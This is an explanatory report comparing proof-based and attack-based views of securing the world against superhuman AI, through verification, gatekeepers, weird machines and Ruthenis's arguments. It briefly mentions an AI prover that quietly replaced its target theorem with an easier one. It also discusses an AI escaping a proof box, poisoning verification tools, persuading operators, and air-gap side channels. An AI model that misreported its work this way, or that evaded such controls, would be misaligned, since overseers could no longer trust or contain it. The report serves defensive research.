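# Proof or exploit: why experts disagree about whether the world can be secured against superhuman AI

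## Two ways of judging whether a system is secure

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether people could defend the world against an AI more capable than any human. Such an AI might turn hostile or serve someone who means harm. It could break into computer networks, help design a pathogen, or persuade people to help with either. Some experts think that enough careful work on software, institutions and public health would leave it no way to cause a catastrophe. Others think that any defence people could build would have weaknesses that the AI would find.

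Computer security specialists have long worked in two ways that resemble these positions. Some write down exactly what a system must do and then prove mathematically that it does so. Others take a finished system and look for ways to make it do something it shouldn't. One explanation of the dispute about AI is that people extend one or the other approach from computers to the world at large. Judging that explanation requires knowing what each approach can establish, which a program of a few lines can illustrate.

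### What "defensible" means

In this report, the world is defensible if people can secure it well enough that a hostile or misused superhuman AI could not cause a catastrophe. "Superhuman" means better than the best people at the tasks that matter for an attack, including finding weaknesses that nobody has noticed. A defensible world could still suffer lesser harms, such as thieves emptying bank accounts or a hospital's network going down for a week.

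Alignment differs from defensibility because it is a property of the AI itself, rather than of everything around it. An AI is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intended. Assessing defensibility means assuming the worst about the AI or its user. Even a perfectly aligned model doesn't make the world defensible, because a rival company might run a hostile one, or a user could ask a model that faithfully carries out requests to help create a plague. A badly aligned AI in a defensible world would still do damage, but only a limited amount.

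People who give the same yes-or-no answer about whether the world can be secured against superhuman AI may agree on little else. One person may answer "no" because they believe no defence could work even in principle, while another may answer "no" because they believe a defence is possible but nobody will pay for it in time.

### A proof about a sorting program

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or design meets a specification, which is a precise written statement of what the system must and must not do. For example, the programmer of a program that sorts lists of numbers might specify that, for every input list, each number in the output is no greater than the number after it.

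There are infinitely many possible lists, so testing can only sample them, but a proof covers them all. One simple method, insertion sort, sets aside the first number, sorts the rest, and then inserts the first number where it belongs. The proof follows the same steps. An empty list is already in order. If the program correctly sorts every list of *n* numbers, it also sorts every list of *n* + 1, because inserting a number where it belongs in an ordered list keeps the list in order. By induction, the program works for lists of every length. In formal verification, the programmer writes this argument in a logical language, and a second program, the proof checker, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

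A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets the specification, because an empty list contains no neighbouring numbers in the wrong order. A proof of this is valid, and the checker will accept it. But the programmer forgot to write down the obvious requirement that the output must have the same elements as the input.

Even this repair takes some care. If "the same elements" means only that the same values appear, a program may turn the list 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and lose a duplicate. The requirement has to be that every value occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input. For the input 3, 1, 3 the candidate requirements sort good answers from bad ones as follows:

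| Output | In ascending order | Same values | Each value equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty list | yes | no | no |
| 1, 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 3, 1, 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 3, 3 | yes | yes | yes |

If the output must be in ascending order and contain each number as often as the input does, every list of numbers has exactly one correct output, so a program that is proven to meet these requirements can't return a wrong answer. It might still return no answer, because many proofs show only that the result is right *if* the program finishes, and a program that runs forever satisfies that too. Ruling this out takes a separate proof that the program halts.

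Even if the programmer supplies all of this, the proof covers only the program's text, which a compiler must translate into machine instructions before a computer can run it. A faulty compiler can turn a correct program into instructions that sort wrongly. The proof also assumes that each number in memory stays the same until the program changes it. Real memory commonly stores numbers as electrical charge, which can leak away or be disturbed from outside. If a stored 3 becomes a 7 halfway through the sort, the output is wrong even though the theorem is still true.

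### Four places where a proved system can fail

In full, the theorem is a conditional: if the compiler translates faithfully, the memory keeps its contents, and the other background assumptions hold, then the output meets the specification for every input. A valid theorem of this form never becomes false, but an attacker can still succeed by finding a harmful behaviour that the specification permits or by making one of the assumptions untrue. Cryptographers' security proofs are also conditional. Such a proof shows that breaking a scheme, as cryptographers define breaking, would require solving a mathematical problem that they assume to be hard.

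The fault in the empty-list program lies in its specification. People can always add another requirement, but no procedure can certify that the specification is complete, because it would have to be compared with what they wanted, which exists only in their heads. Two independent reviewers may well overlook the same obvious point for the same reason.

The faulty compiler is a failure in the trusted base, which is everything a proof assumes without proving: the compiler, the hardware, and any unverified code that runs alongside the program, such as the operating system. Engineers can shrink the trusted base, for example by verifying the compiler too, but they still have to assume that the hardware works as its manual describes.

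A model gap is a difference between the world as a proof describes it and the world in which the system runs. It is easy to confuse with a weak trusted base, since both can involve hardware. Checking a compiler against its description will expose a bug in the compiler, which is part of the trusted base, but not a model gap, where the description itself leaves out something that matters. The proof about insertion sort, for example, does not include time. Insertion sort finishes sooner on a list that is nearly in order, so someone who times it learns a little about a list they were not supposed to see. Security engineers call such a leak a side channel, meaning that information escapes through physical behaviour the specification does not mention, such as timing or power use. Verifiers can deal with timing by adding time to the model and a requirement about it, but someone first has to notice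 that time matters.

Finally, the proof itself may be wrong. People make mistakes in pen-and-paper proofs, and a proof checker is a program that may have bugs. A user can also give the checker contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows, including that the program is correct. The checker is technically part of the trusted base, but a bad proof differs from a bad compiler because it leaves the theorem unproven, rather than proven but irrelevant. This is probably the easiest of the weak points to guard, because designers can keep the checker's core small enough for people to read, and a second checker, written by other people, can check the same proof.

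People with a proof-oriented outlook seek security by stating exactly what a system must do and proving that it does it. The best of them are aware of the "if" clauses in their proofs and regard them as a list of remaining work.

### Judging a system by attacking it

Many organisations test their security by hiring a red team, a group of people with permission to attack a system to find its weaknesses. A red team needs only one attack that works, whereas a verifier has to establish something about every input.

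The same asymmetry makes security harder than most engineering. A bridge builder looks for a design that will stand, but a security engineer looks for one that will withstand every attack an opponent could carry out. Failed attacks are evidence that a design is secure, but they don't prove it, because the next attack may succeed.

A successful attack, on the other hand, shows that the system is insecure. There is no argument over assumptions, because the red team worked on the real machine, including its compiler and memory. The attack can also reveal a model gap that nobody had identified. A red team's failure to find anything is harder to interpret. The system may be strong, or the team may have lacked time or imagination, or its contract may have forbidden the methods a criminal would try first. The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier has long warned that anyone can invent a security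 system that they themselves cannot break, which is why designers need other people to attack their work.

Schneier also gave the underlying habit its best-known name, the "security mindset". He says that engineers think about how to make things work, while people with the security mindset think about how to make them fail. His example, from a 2008 essay, also appears in *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, an essay on hacking by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Schneier and a friend opened a toy ant farm and found no ants, only a card to fill in with an address where the company would post them. The friend was surprised that you could get ants by post. Schneier was struck that the company would send live ants to anybody whose address he wrote on the card. The scheme's designers had assumed, probably without noticing, that whoever sent the card would give their own address.

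*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, distinguishes the security mindset from ordinary paranoia. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking each one. The security mindset also requires defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions. An ordinarily paranoid programmer worries that an intruder will read the file of users' passwords, and so puts it in a specially protected part of the disk. Someone with the security mindset is uneasy about depending on that protection at all. The standard remedy is to store scrambled values from which nobody can easily recover the passwords, so that the system no longer relies on the assumption that the file will stay secret, and its theft does less harm.

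MIRI also explains why a system can be both reliable and insecure. Accidents produce strange states at random, but an adversary seeks them out, including in parts of the system's possible behaviour that its designer never imagined. For example, a program might misbehave on only one of 2⁶⁴ possible inputs (about eighteen billion billion). At a billion random inputs per second, it would take about 585 years on average to hit that one. The program is very reliable by ordinary engineering standards, but an attacker who works out which input triggers the failure can make it fail every time.

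People with an exploit-oriented outlook judge a system's security by looking for ways to make it do what its designers did not intend.

### The mathematician and the hacker

Nobody can think about a whole computer at once, so people work in abstraction layers, levels at which one can describe and use a system without knowing the levels beneath. A programmer writes "sort this list" without thinking about circuits, and a circuit designer can ignore most of the physics of silicon. The two outlooks differ on how far to trust these layers.

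Gwern says that mathematicians and hackers approach a program from opposite directions. A mathematician restates a messy program at higher and higher levels of abstraction, until it is so simple that its correctness is plain. A hacker prefers the program in its most concrete form, where one can search every path of execution for one that ends badly. The mathematician considers most of the complexity accidental, while the hacker considers all of it essential because any detail might be one that could be exploited. Gwern grants that both arrive at something truer than what they started with.

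The hacker's skill is thus a kind of deliberate forgetting, which Gwern calls "unseeing". Hotel guests assume that people enter a room through its locked door, while a burglar notices that the wall is thin board and could be a way in too. An office worker assumes that a visitor is authorised, when the guard at the entrance may only have checked the colour of a badge. Expertise can make unseeing harder, because an expert has more assumptions to set aside.

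These examples rest on a common argument. The description of an operating system includes permissions, but the machine contains only bits, and at some depth no bit represents a permission. The properties that people rely on at a high level do not exist at lower levels, so nothing there automatically preserves them. Gwern concludes that routes around the high-level rules must exist unless somebody carefully engineers them away. A verifier could accept this argument and reply that a proof provides that careful engineering, one layer at a time. A hacker would answer that the engineer's idea of what needs care is itself an abstraction, with the same weakness.

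The two approaches overlap more in practice than the contrast above suggests. An exploit proves that a program is incorrect, and a hacker who checked every path through a program and found nothing wrong would have verified it, at that level of description. Both camps use some of the same software to search for flaws. The difference is that after an exhaustive search finds nothing, a mathematician may reasonably consider the job done, while a hacker wonders whether there are flaws at the next level down.

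### Ruthenis's claim

In 2025 Thane Ruthenis, who does mathematical research on AI alignment and writes on the web forum LessWrong, applied this contrast to the argument over superhuman AI. Ruthenis was prompted by Kokotajlo's debate with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). Ruthenis had the impression that many disagreements about whether the world can be made robust to a superintelligent attack are "downstream" of whether people adopt a mathematician's or a hacker's mindset.

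Gwern's contrast dealt mostly with programs, locks and magic tricks. Ruthenis extended it to everything an AI might attack, picturing the world as a stack of layers that includes living cells, human minds, governments and computers. The mathematician thinks every layer is approximately sound, so defenders can secure each one on its own terms, for instance by proving code correct or inoculating people against engineered viruses. This would take difficult, deliberate work, but the work could be finished. The hacker thinks it would never end, because every layer has exploitable flaws and so do the tools people use to patch them. Ruthenis sides with the hacker and thinks it is close to impossible for anything less than a superintelligence to build a complicated system that could withstand attack.

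This conflates a claim about people with a claim about the world. The claim about people is that they disagree because they have different habits of mind. One could test it by finding out whether people who verify systems for a living are more hopeful than people who break into them, and whether the gap remains once both groups agree on how capable the AI is and how much time the defenders have. Ruthenis, a mathematical researcher, takes the hacker's side, which is a small reason not to infer people's outlook from their occupation. Someone may also come to think like a hacker because they have seen many abstractions fail. In that case, the evidence explains their opinion, and their mindset adds little to the explanation.

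The claim about the world is that abstraction layers leak, and that defenders cannot stop the leaks well enough. Whether it is true does not depend on anybody's psychology. If every verifier were an optimist and every red-teamer a pessimist, each group might be generalising from the systems it works on, and one of them could still be right. Evidence has to come from what happened to systems that people proved secure, and from what more capable attackers manage to do to them.

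Knowing whether every layer of a system leaks would not by itself settle whether the world can be defended. The time a sort takes reveals something about the list, for example, but in most settings this does no harm. For a leak to lead to catastrophe, an attacker has to reach it, exploit it before anyone closes it, and use it to get to something that matters on a very large scale. Someone could believe that every layer leaks and still think the world is defensible, as long as defenders could reliably stop attackers at one of these steps.

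## The case for defence by proof

The best-known argument for defending the world by proof comes from *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher. They urge readers to adopt a security mindset and to expect a powerful AI to find the flaws in whatever people build. This is nearly the opposite of the view Ruthenis attributes to the mathematician, who thinks that each layer of the world is approximately sound. Tegmark and Omohundro share the hacker's low opinion of existing systems, and conclude that people should replace the critical ones with systems that provably lack such flaws.

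### The argument in four steps

1. If a system has a flaw, a strong enough adversary will probably find it, and a malicious one will exploit it.
2. Testing cannot show that no flaws remain. Only a proof excludes every flaw of a stated kind.
3. However intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what is provably impossible", and it can't produce a valid proof of something false.
4. AI will soon make proofs cheap to find, and they are already cheap to check.

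If the first three steps are right, people need proofs. The fourth adds that they can get them.

Tegmark and Omohundro would put the proof checker inside the hardware. A chip would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet the chip's specification. This extends what George Necula called proof-carrying code in 1998. DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories would also check for proofs before operating. An AI could write the program and its proof, but not the checker, so nobody would have to trust the AI.

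Suppose terrorists want to use an AI to design a virus, a laboratory to make it and drones to spread it. Under this scheme, the chips would not run an uncertified AI, the synthesiser would not make the DNA, and the drones would not take off. The attackers would have to get past every one of these controls. But the scheme depends on every maker of powerful hardware taking part, which Tegmark and Omohundro would require by law. They expect the scheme to be expensive, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, compared with world output of about $105 trillion in 2023.

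### What a missing proof implies

Tegmark and Omohundro base the first step on Gödel's completeness theorem. Under this theorem, any statement that is true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because a computer has a finite number of states, they argue, there must be a way to violate any safety property of the computer that has no proof.

For a single machine, we can see this without Gödel. Suppose we listed every state the machine can reach. If none is unsafe, the list is a proof of safety. If one is unsafe, the route to it is an attack.

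This is correct, but a proof can exist without anyone having it. A machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so nobody will ever list them all. A shorter proof may exist that no one has found. So if nobody has proved a system safe, it doesn't logically follow that the system is unsafe.

The attacker faces the same enormous numbers. Strictly speaking, "no outsider can get in" is false of every system protected by a secret key, because an outsider might guess the key. A guess at a 128-bit key has about a one in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of being correct. This is a flaw in the logician's sense, but no adversary will ever exploit it by guessing. Cryptographers therefore prove something weaker than impossibility, and much of what is called "provably impossible" in the third step is impossible only in this weaker sense.

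Omohundro has since stated the claim more cautiously, in reply to critics who think advocates of verification promise too much. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who professes to like formal verification, made that complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Omohundro replied that such critics have the implication backwards. He argues that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe, and that the stronger AI becomes, the more likely it is that something will find the flaw. He does not claim that verification makes safety easy.

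In this form the claim is a plausible generalisation from experience. A large program can take more paths than its designers considered. If they can't produce an argument that covers every path, the program would be safe only by luck. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that good programmers already have an argument in mind for why their code works, and that a formal proof spells it out.

If the reversed implication holds, proof is necessary for security, but it may not be sufficient or even possible. Anyone who believes that unproved systems will fall and that most of what matters can't be proved secure should therefore conclude that the world can't be defended.

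### Finding proofs and checking them

Formal proofs are hard to find because a proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. But checking a proof is mechanical. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof language Metamath that has only 300 lines of code and whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. A very capable and completely untrustworthy AI can therefore search for a proof, while a program short enough for a person to read checks the result.

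Breaking a proof into parts makes the search much easier. If there are 2ⁿ candidates for a proof of length *n*, finding a proof of length 2*n* all at once means searching 2²ⁿ candidates, but finding its two halves separately means searching only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For *n* = 20, that is about two million candidates instead of about a trillion. This requires first guessing a good halfway point. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to be good at this, because programmers already divide their code into small functions, each with an informal reason why it works.

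In 2023 this was a forecast, and verifying an entire operating-system kernel had taken people what Tegmark and Omohundro called "gargantuan effort". AI agents now write such proofs. In *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, a talk at an Ethereum conference, Hirai (2026) said that verifying software was cheaper than ever, but asked how anyone knows that what they have proved corresponds to reality. Hirai advises using programming languages that can be described in a few pages, rather than tens of thousands, so that a person can compare the definitions in the proof with what they know of the real thing.

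Tegmark and Omohundro divide the production of verified software into four jobs: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They want people to write the specification with AI's help, and AI to do the other three. As those three become easier, security depends more on the specification.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned the argument into a research agenda. The seventeen authors included Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They object to relying on tests alone. OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users got round its safeguards within a day. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, they add, while better theory later brought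 the rate below 0.4% per decade. (Bridges are an easier case, since hardly anybody is trying to make them fall down.)

Their alternative has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A *specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the AI meets the specification in the world the model describes, or puts a bound on the probability that it fails to.

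For a self-driving car, the world model would contain driving scenarios, including weather, road layouts and the behaviour of pedestrians. The specification would be a ranked set of driving rules. It would apply to the whole car rather than its vision software, because nobody can define exactly what it means to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image, but people can say what it means for the car not to hit one. Monitors would check during the drive that the model's assumptions still held. If the assumptions failed, a backup system would take over with a shorter list of rules, such as those for stopping safely.

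Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would give. World models range from black-box simulators trained on data, to causal models audited by experts, to models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The weakest specifications are the intuitions of human judges, and the strongest would encode everything people might want in every context. The scale for verifiers has eleven levels, from no guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read, and only the top three give strong guarantees.

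The guarantee can be no better than the world model, and the paper gives a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand, even though the proof is equally valid in both cases. An adversary makes ε harder to estimate because it will look for situations in which the model is wrong.

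Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to specify. The term is vague, and whether a chatbot's advice causes harm may depend on a great many facts about the world. A measurable substitute may track harm well but can stop doing so once a capable AI optimises for it. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. They infer that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable when the AI is a strong planner.

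People are also hard to model. The authors doubt that anyone could make a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and proving safety for all of them. This is cautious, but the result depends heavily on what the set includes. Very little will be provable if it includes an operator handing over the keys because the AI persuaded them to, but without that possibility the guarantee does not cover persuasion.

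Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that an AI could not carry out a complicated plan reliably unless accurate models were possible. I think this proves too little, because an attacker needs an accurate model of only one route to its goal, while the defender needs a model that covers every route. Their better reply is that any plan for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires people to write those assumptions down, where others can dispute them.

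### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government funds, has tried to put this agenda into practice. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, behind a "gatekeeper" that lets an output through only if it comes with a proof. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to run powerful AI only behind such a gatekeeper.

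In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the phase that would have developed specialised AI for writing the models and proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than expected, so ordinary AI models would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that phase went into tools for modelling and verification.

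The political half of the plan fared worse. Nora Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems because, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, it had been wrong to think that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

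A gatekeeper protects the world only from the AI behind it, so one developer who refuses to use gatekeepers can undo the plan. Verified software gives a power station some protection even from that developer's AI. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems once communicated over dedicated wires and now use the internet.

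ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects in a programme that runs until the end of 2027. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The programme has also made room for the exploit-oriented outlook. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), the call for proposals offered £2–3 million to a red team that would attack with AI tools, alongside £2.5–3.5 million to each team that would build verified defences. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* asks whether verification methods are ready for a "Y2K-scale effort", a reference to the worldwide repair of computers that could not handle the year 2000. Ammann expects that as proofs multiply, trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", so part of the money goes towards helping people write and audit those.

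### Buterin's verified core

Vitalik Buterin, whose debate with Kokotajlo prompted Ruthenis's claim, made a narrower case on 18 May 2026. *A shallow dive into formal verification* (Buterin, 2026) responds to people who think AI will find so many bugs that secure code becomes impossible. In a post quoted in *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* (Inabinet, 2026), Buterin says he has "a much more optimistic take". He thinks the danger is severe but temporary, and that defenders can use the same AI to remove the bugs and will end up better placed than before it existed.

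Buterin thinks that verification works best where the goal is much simpler than the program that achieves it. One example is a STARK, a cryptographic method that lets one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. The software is intricate, but the main requirement fits in a sentence: if the method accepts that program *P* turns input *x* into output *y*, then either *P* does so or someone has broken the hash function the method relies on. An AI can also write fast code that hardly anybody could read, then prove that it behaves exactly like a slow, readable version.

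Buterin expects software to divide into a secure core and insecure edges, so that not everything has to be verified. The core would include at least part of the operating system's kernel, Ethereum and, he hopes, much of the hardware. Programmers would keep the core small and put most of the extra effort that AI makes available into proving it correct. Programs at the edges could be written hastily and full of bugs, because each would run in a sandbox that gives it only the permissions it needs. If one failed, the core would still protect the user's money and data.

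Buterin accepts that a proved system can fail in any of the four places already described. In the essay's examples, programmers left part of the code unverified or forgot to specify an important property. Ten versions of Ethereum's software might be provably equivalent and still share a fatal mistake. Buterin once found that an AI prover had replaced the statement it was supposed to prove with an easier one, so someone still has to read the final theorem.

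Buterin also grants that no proof can compare software with what people intended. He therefore recommends stating the intention in several ways, as code, tests, types and theorems, and having a computer check that they agree. For the sorting program, a few worked examples would have exposed the missing requirement. This method catches slips, but it can't catch anything nobody thought of.

Dividing a system into core and edges does not prevent harm done through access that the core is meant to allow. A verified core can guarantee that only the holder of a key can move some money, but if an AI persuades the holder to move it, the core will carry out the instruction. Similarly, a sandboxed email program needs permission to read email, so a flaw in it can expose anything it is allowed to read.

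### One imperfect layer

Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on formal methods and AI security, claims even less for proof. In a 2025 LessWrong post, Dougherty distinguishes the gap between a program and its specification from the gap between the specification and the world. A proof closes only the first. Dougherty therefore treats verification as one slice in the Swiss cheese model of accident prevention, in which every slice has holes but a stack of slices stops most things. The holes in verification include side channels.

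Dougherty has also given up on proving things about the AI itself. When Gross and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a tiny neural network on a toy problem, the computation needed for a proof grew almost as the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width required nearly eight times as much. Omohundro agrees that this route is impractical for today's large models and relies instead on gatekeepers that check their outputs.

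Dougherty wants to use proofs for two things. The first is to harden infrastructure, such as the power grid and the software administrators use to log in to remote machines, to slow down an AI that has escaped its developers. The second is to build a box from which an AI can affect the world only through code that it has proved meets a specification. Dougherty thinks an arbitrarily powerful superintelligence could probably still get out, but bets that AI will become superhuman at writing proofs well before it becomes that dangerous. If so, there will be a period in which the box is both practical and useful.

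Advocates of proof disagree on this point. Omohundro has told Dougherty that it would be better to close the gap between the specification and the world than to settle for layers of defence. Anyone who expects an adversary to find every hole has reason to agree, because that adversary could get through all the layers. Layers help more against an attacker with limited time and ability, and Dougherty's proposal is mainly meant to stop that kind of attacker.

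### Which requirements people can write down

For self-contained software, the four steps hold up well if "impossible" can also mean "as hard as a problem assumed to be hard". For anything else, they depend on whether anybody can supply the specification.

| Requirement | Can people specify it now? | What a proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A program sorts any list correctly | Yes | The compiler and the hardware |
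| Nobody can log in without valid credentials | Yes | Stolen or guessable credentials |
| A DNA synthesiser makes only sequences on an approved list | Yes | Whether the list is safe, and tampering with the machine |
| A self-driving car hits nobody in a given set of scenarios | Partly | Situations outside the set |
| A chatbot never gives harmful advice | No | – |
| An AI does not drive humanity extinct | No | – |

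The login requirement is, as Tegmark and Omohundro say, "quite easy" to write. They also report that for 15 years the code meant to prevent unauthorised launches of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros. A perfectly verified lock with that code would have met its specification, because anyone who typed eight zeros had valid credentials.

The DNA synthesiser shows how the proof-oriented camp handles requirements that nobody can write formally. No one can define "harmless DNA" that way, so Omohundro proposes that a biosafety board list the permitted sequences, and that the proof show only that the machine makes nothing else. This is a sensible division of labour, since the board makes the judgement about biology and the proof protects its decision from interference. It is also much more modest than the 2023 paper's idea of AI that would produce only biochemical designs "provably safe for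 humans".

The same substitution could work for many other dangerous machines. To make the world defensible, someone also has to establish that the guarded machines cover every route to catastrophe. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this when they require the world model to include all future effects relevant to safety. Two lines are enough to state what must never go wrong in a sorting program, but nobody has a complete list of the world's routes to catastrophe, and no proof will cover a route missing from the list.

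## The case that any defence will have holes

Ruthenis thinks that defenders would have to list every way in which one part of the world can affect another, and that nobody could complete such a list. A superintelligence would need only one way that they had left out. On this view, preparations might delay such an AI but would not stop it.

### Attacks that cross layers

Ruthenis's main example is an air-gapped server, one disconnected from every network. The noise of its hard drive can carry data to a nearby microphone, even though the owner assumes the machine has no way to send anything out.

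Each half of this attack looks harmless on its own. Whoever guards the hardware sees a microphone that isn't attached to anything, while whoever guards the software sees a program using the disk normally. Two experts who each check their own layer thoroughly will both miss the attack, because it exists only in the combination. Ruthenis expects similar failures elsewhere, such as a sound policy that fails because someone has compromised the official who enforces it, or a vaccine that never arrives because someone has sabotaged the supply line.

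The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten layers need ten separate reviews, but they form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more.

Someone who does verification could answer that each discovery can be added to the model, as time was for the sorting program. Ruthenis grants that a competent mathematician can defend against hardware flaws after thinking of them, but thinks the mathematician still looks mainly for attacks within a layer.

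However, defenders can prevent a combination without foreseeing it. An attack that needs a microphone fails in a room where microphones are banned, even if whoever wrote the rule never thought about hard drives. Many facilities for secret work ban phones and other personal electronics as a general precaution of this kind. An attack that crosses layers is harder to notice, but it also has more steps, all of which have to succeed. Broad bans aren't practical everywhere, though, because some places, such as hospitals, need phones to operate.

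The same effect occurs inside software. *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026), a paper on platforms that chain automated steps together, describes two stages that are each correct but that together allow a computation neither allows alone, because the second stage accepts the first's output without checking it. Verifiers can deal with this by proving that the first stage's output always satisfies the second's input assumptions. Without that proof, valid proofs about each stage don't amount to a proof about the whole system. But the method needs a specification for each part, and nobody has one for the official who enforces a policy.

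### Weird machines

Gwern argues that unintended routes exist because permissions disappear at a machine's lower levels. *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* compares permissions with colour, because explaining colour in terms of atoms means describing things that have no colour.

A small example shows where attack routes come from. Suppose a program stores the day of the week in one byte, which can hold 256 values. Seven of them stand for days, and the other 249 mean nothing to the programmer. If one of those 249 gets in, the program will keep computing with it. It may return 201 as the day after day 200, because nobody decided what it should do with such values.

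Security researchers call the result a weird machine. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) credits the idea to the computer scientist Sergey Bratus, and Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term to a 2009 talk. The security researcher Thomas Dullien defined the idea precisely in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017). A programmer has in mind an intended machine, with certain states and moves between them. The program imitates that machine on a real computer, which has other states as well. Some of the computer's states correspond to intended ones, and some occur briefly during moves between them. Dullien calls the rest weird states.

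Once the computer is in a weird state, the program keeps applying its ordinary operations to data they weren't designed for. An attacker who chooses the inputs also chooses which operations run and in what order. The inputs in effect become a program for an unintended computer, called a weird machine. Dullien defines an exploit as a program for the weird machine that violates a security property of the intended machine.

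This is why hackers don't expect patching to end. Blocking an exploit stops one program, but the weird machine can probably run others that do the same harm. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) applies this point to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. It describes the potential for weird machines as a consequence of giving a protocol memory, arithmetic, conditions and loops, "not a bug to be patched".

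Dullien concludes that if attackers have enough time to prepare, a program they can't exploit is "the exception, not the rule". But he also proves that exceptions exist, using the example of a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under a 32-bit password, and releases a secret to anyone who sends its password. The attacker can stop the program at any moment and flip any one bit in memory, except in a few protected cells.

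Dullien wrote two versions of this server. One stores the entries in a chain, where each entry records the address of the next, and flipping a single bit in an address is enough to reveal a secret. The other stores them in a plain table, which has no such addresses to corrupt. Dullien proves that flipping a bit in the table version helps an attacker no more than 10,000 extra guesses would. With about 4.3 billion possible passwords, that many guesses have roughly a one in 430,000 chance of success.

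The two versions do the same job, so how much a program leaks depends heavily on how people build it. This supports Buterin's advice to keep critical code small and simple. Ruthenis was talking about complicated systems, so the proof doesn't refute that argument. It also doesn't cover an attacker who can flip two bits. Dullien also warns that experts are bad at judging what attackers can exploit in larger programs. More than once, much of the profession was convinced a flaw was harmless until somebody exploited it.

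### Tools supplied by a hostile AI

The proof-oriented plan lets an untrusted AI write programs and proofs because a checker will catch any false proofs. Ruthenis attacked this idea in a comment under Kokotajlo's post, in a discussion of whether people could bargain with one hostile superintelligence against others. People might ask the AI for tools to verify that it was keeping its word. Ruthenis argued that the AI would poison any such tool, even one that came with a mathematical proof, by designing it to exploit bugs in the proof checker or bugs in human minds that make people misunderstand what the tool does.

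A poisoned program might pass the checker even if the checker has no bugs. Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, examined the scheme that Tegmark and Omohundro want to build into chips. In the scheme's original form, the checker confirms that certain conditions hold at certain points in a program. Two programs that meet the same conditions at those points satisfy the same proof, even if one of them does something extra in between, so a valid proof can still leave room for a weird machine.

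Vanegue considers requiring each proof to fit exactly one program. This would close the gap but also forbid harmless changes, such as rewriting a program to run faster. A later version of the scheme also tracks what each instruction leaves unchanged. Vanegue thinks this version is harder to attack, but still vulnerable where its model of the machine is incomplete.

Ruthenis said that poisoned tools were "guaranteed" not to work, but that is too strong a claim about the checker. If a 300-line checker has no bug that lets a false proof through, no amount of intelligence will get one past it. An AI also cannot put a bug into a program that people wrote and locked away before the AI existed.

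Human misunderstanding is harder to rule out. A theorem can be stated in many ways, and a hostile AI could pick the one people are most likely to misread. It would be safest for people to write the specification without the AI's help and ask it only for the code and the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that people write specifications with AI's help, which gives a hostile AI a chance to suggest misleading ones.

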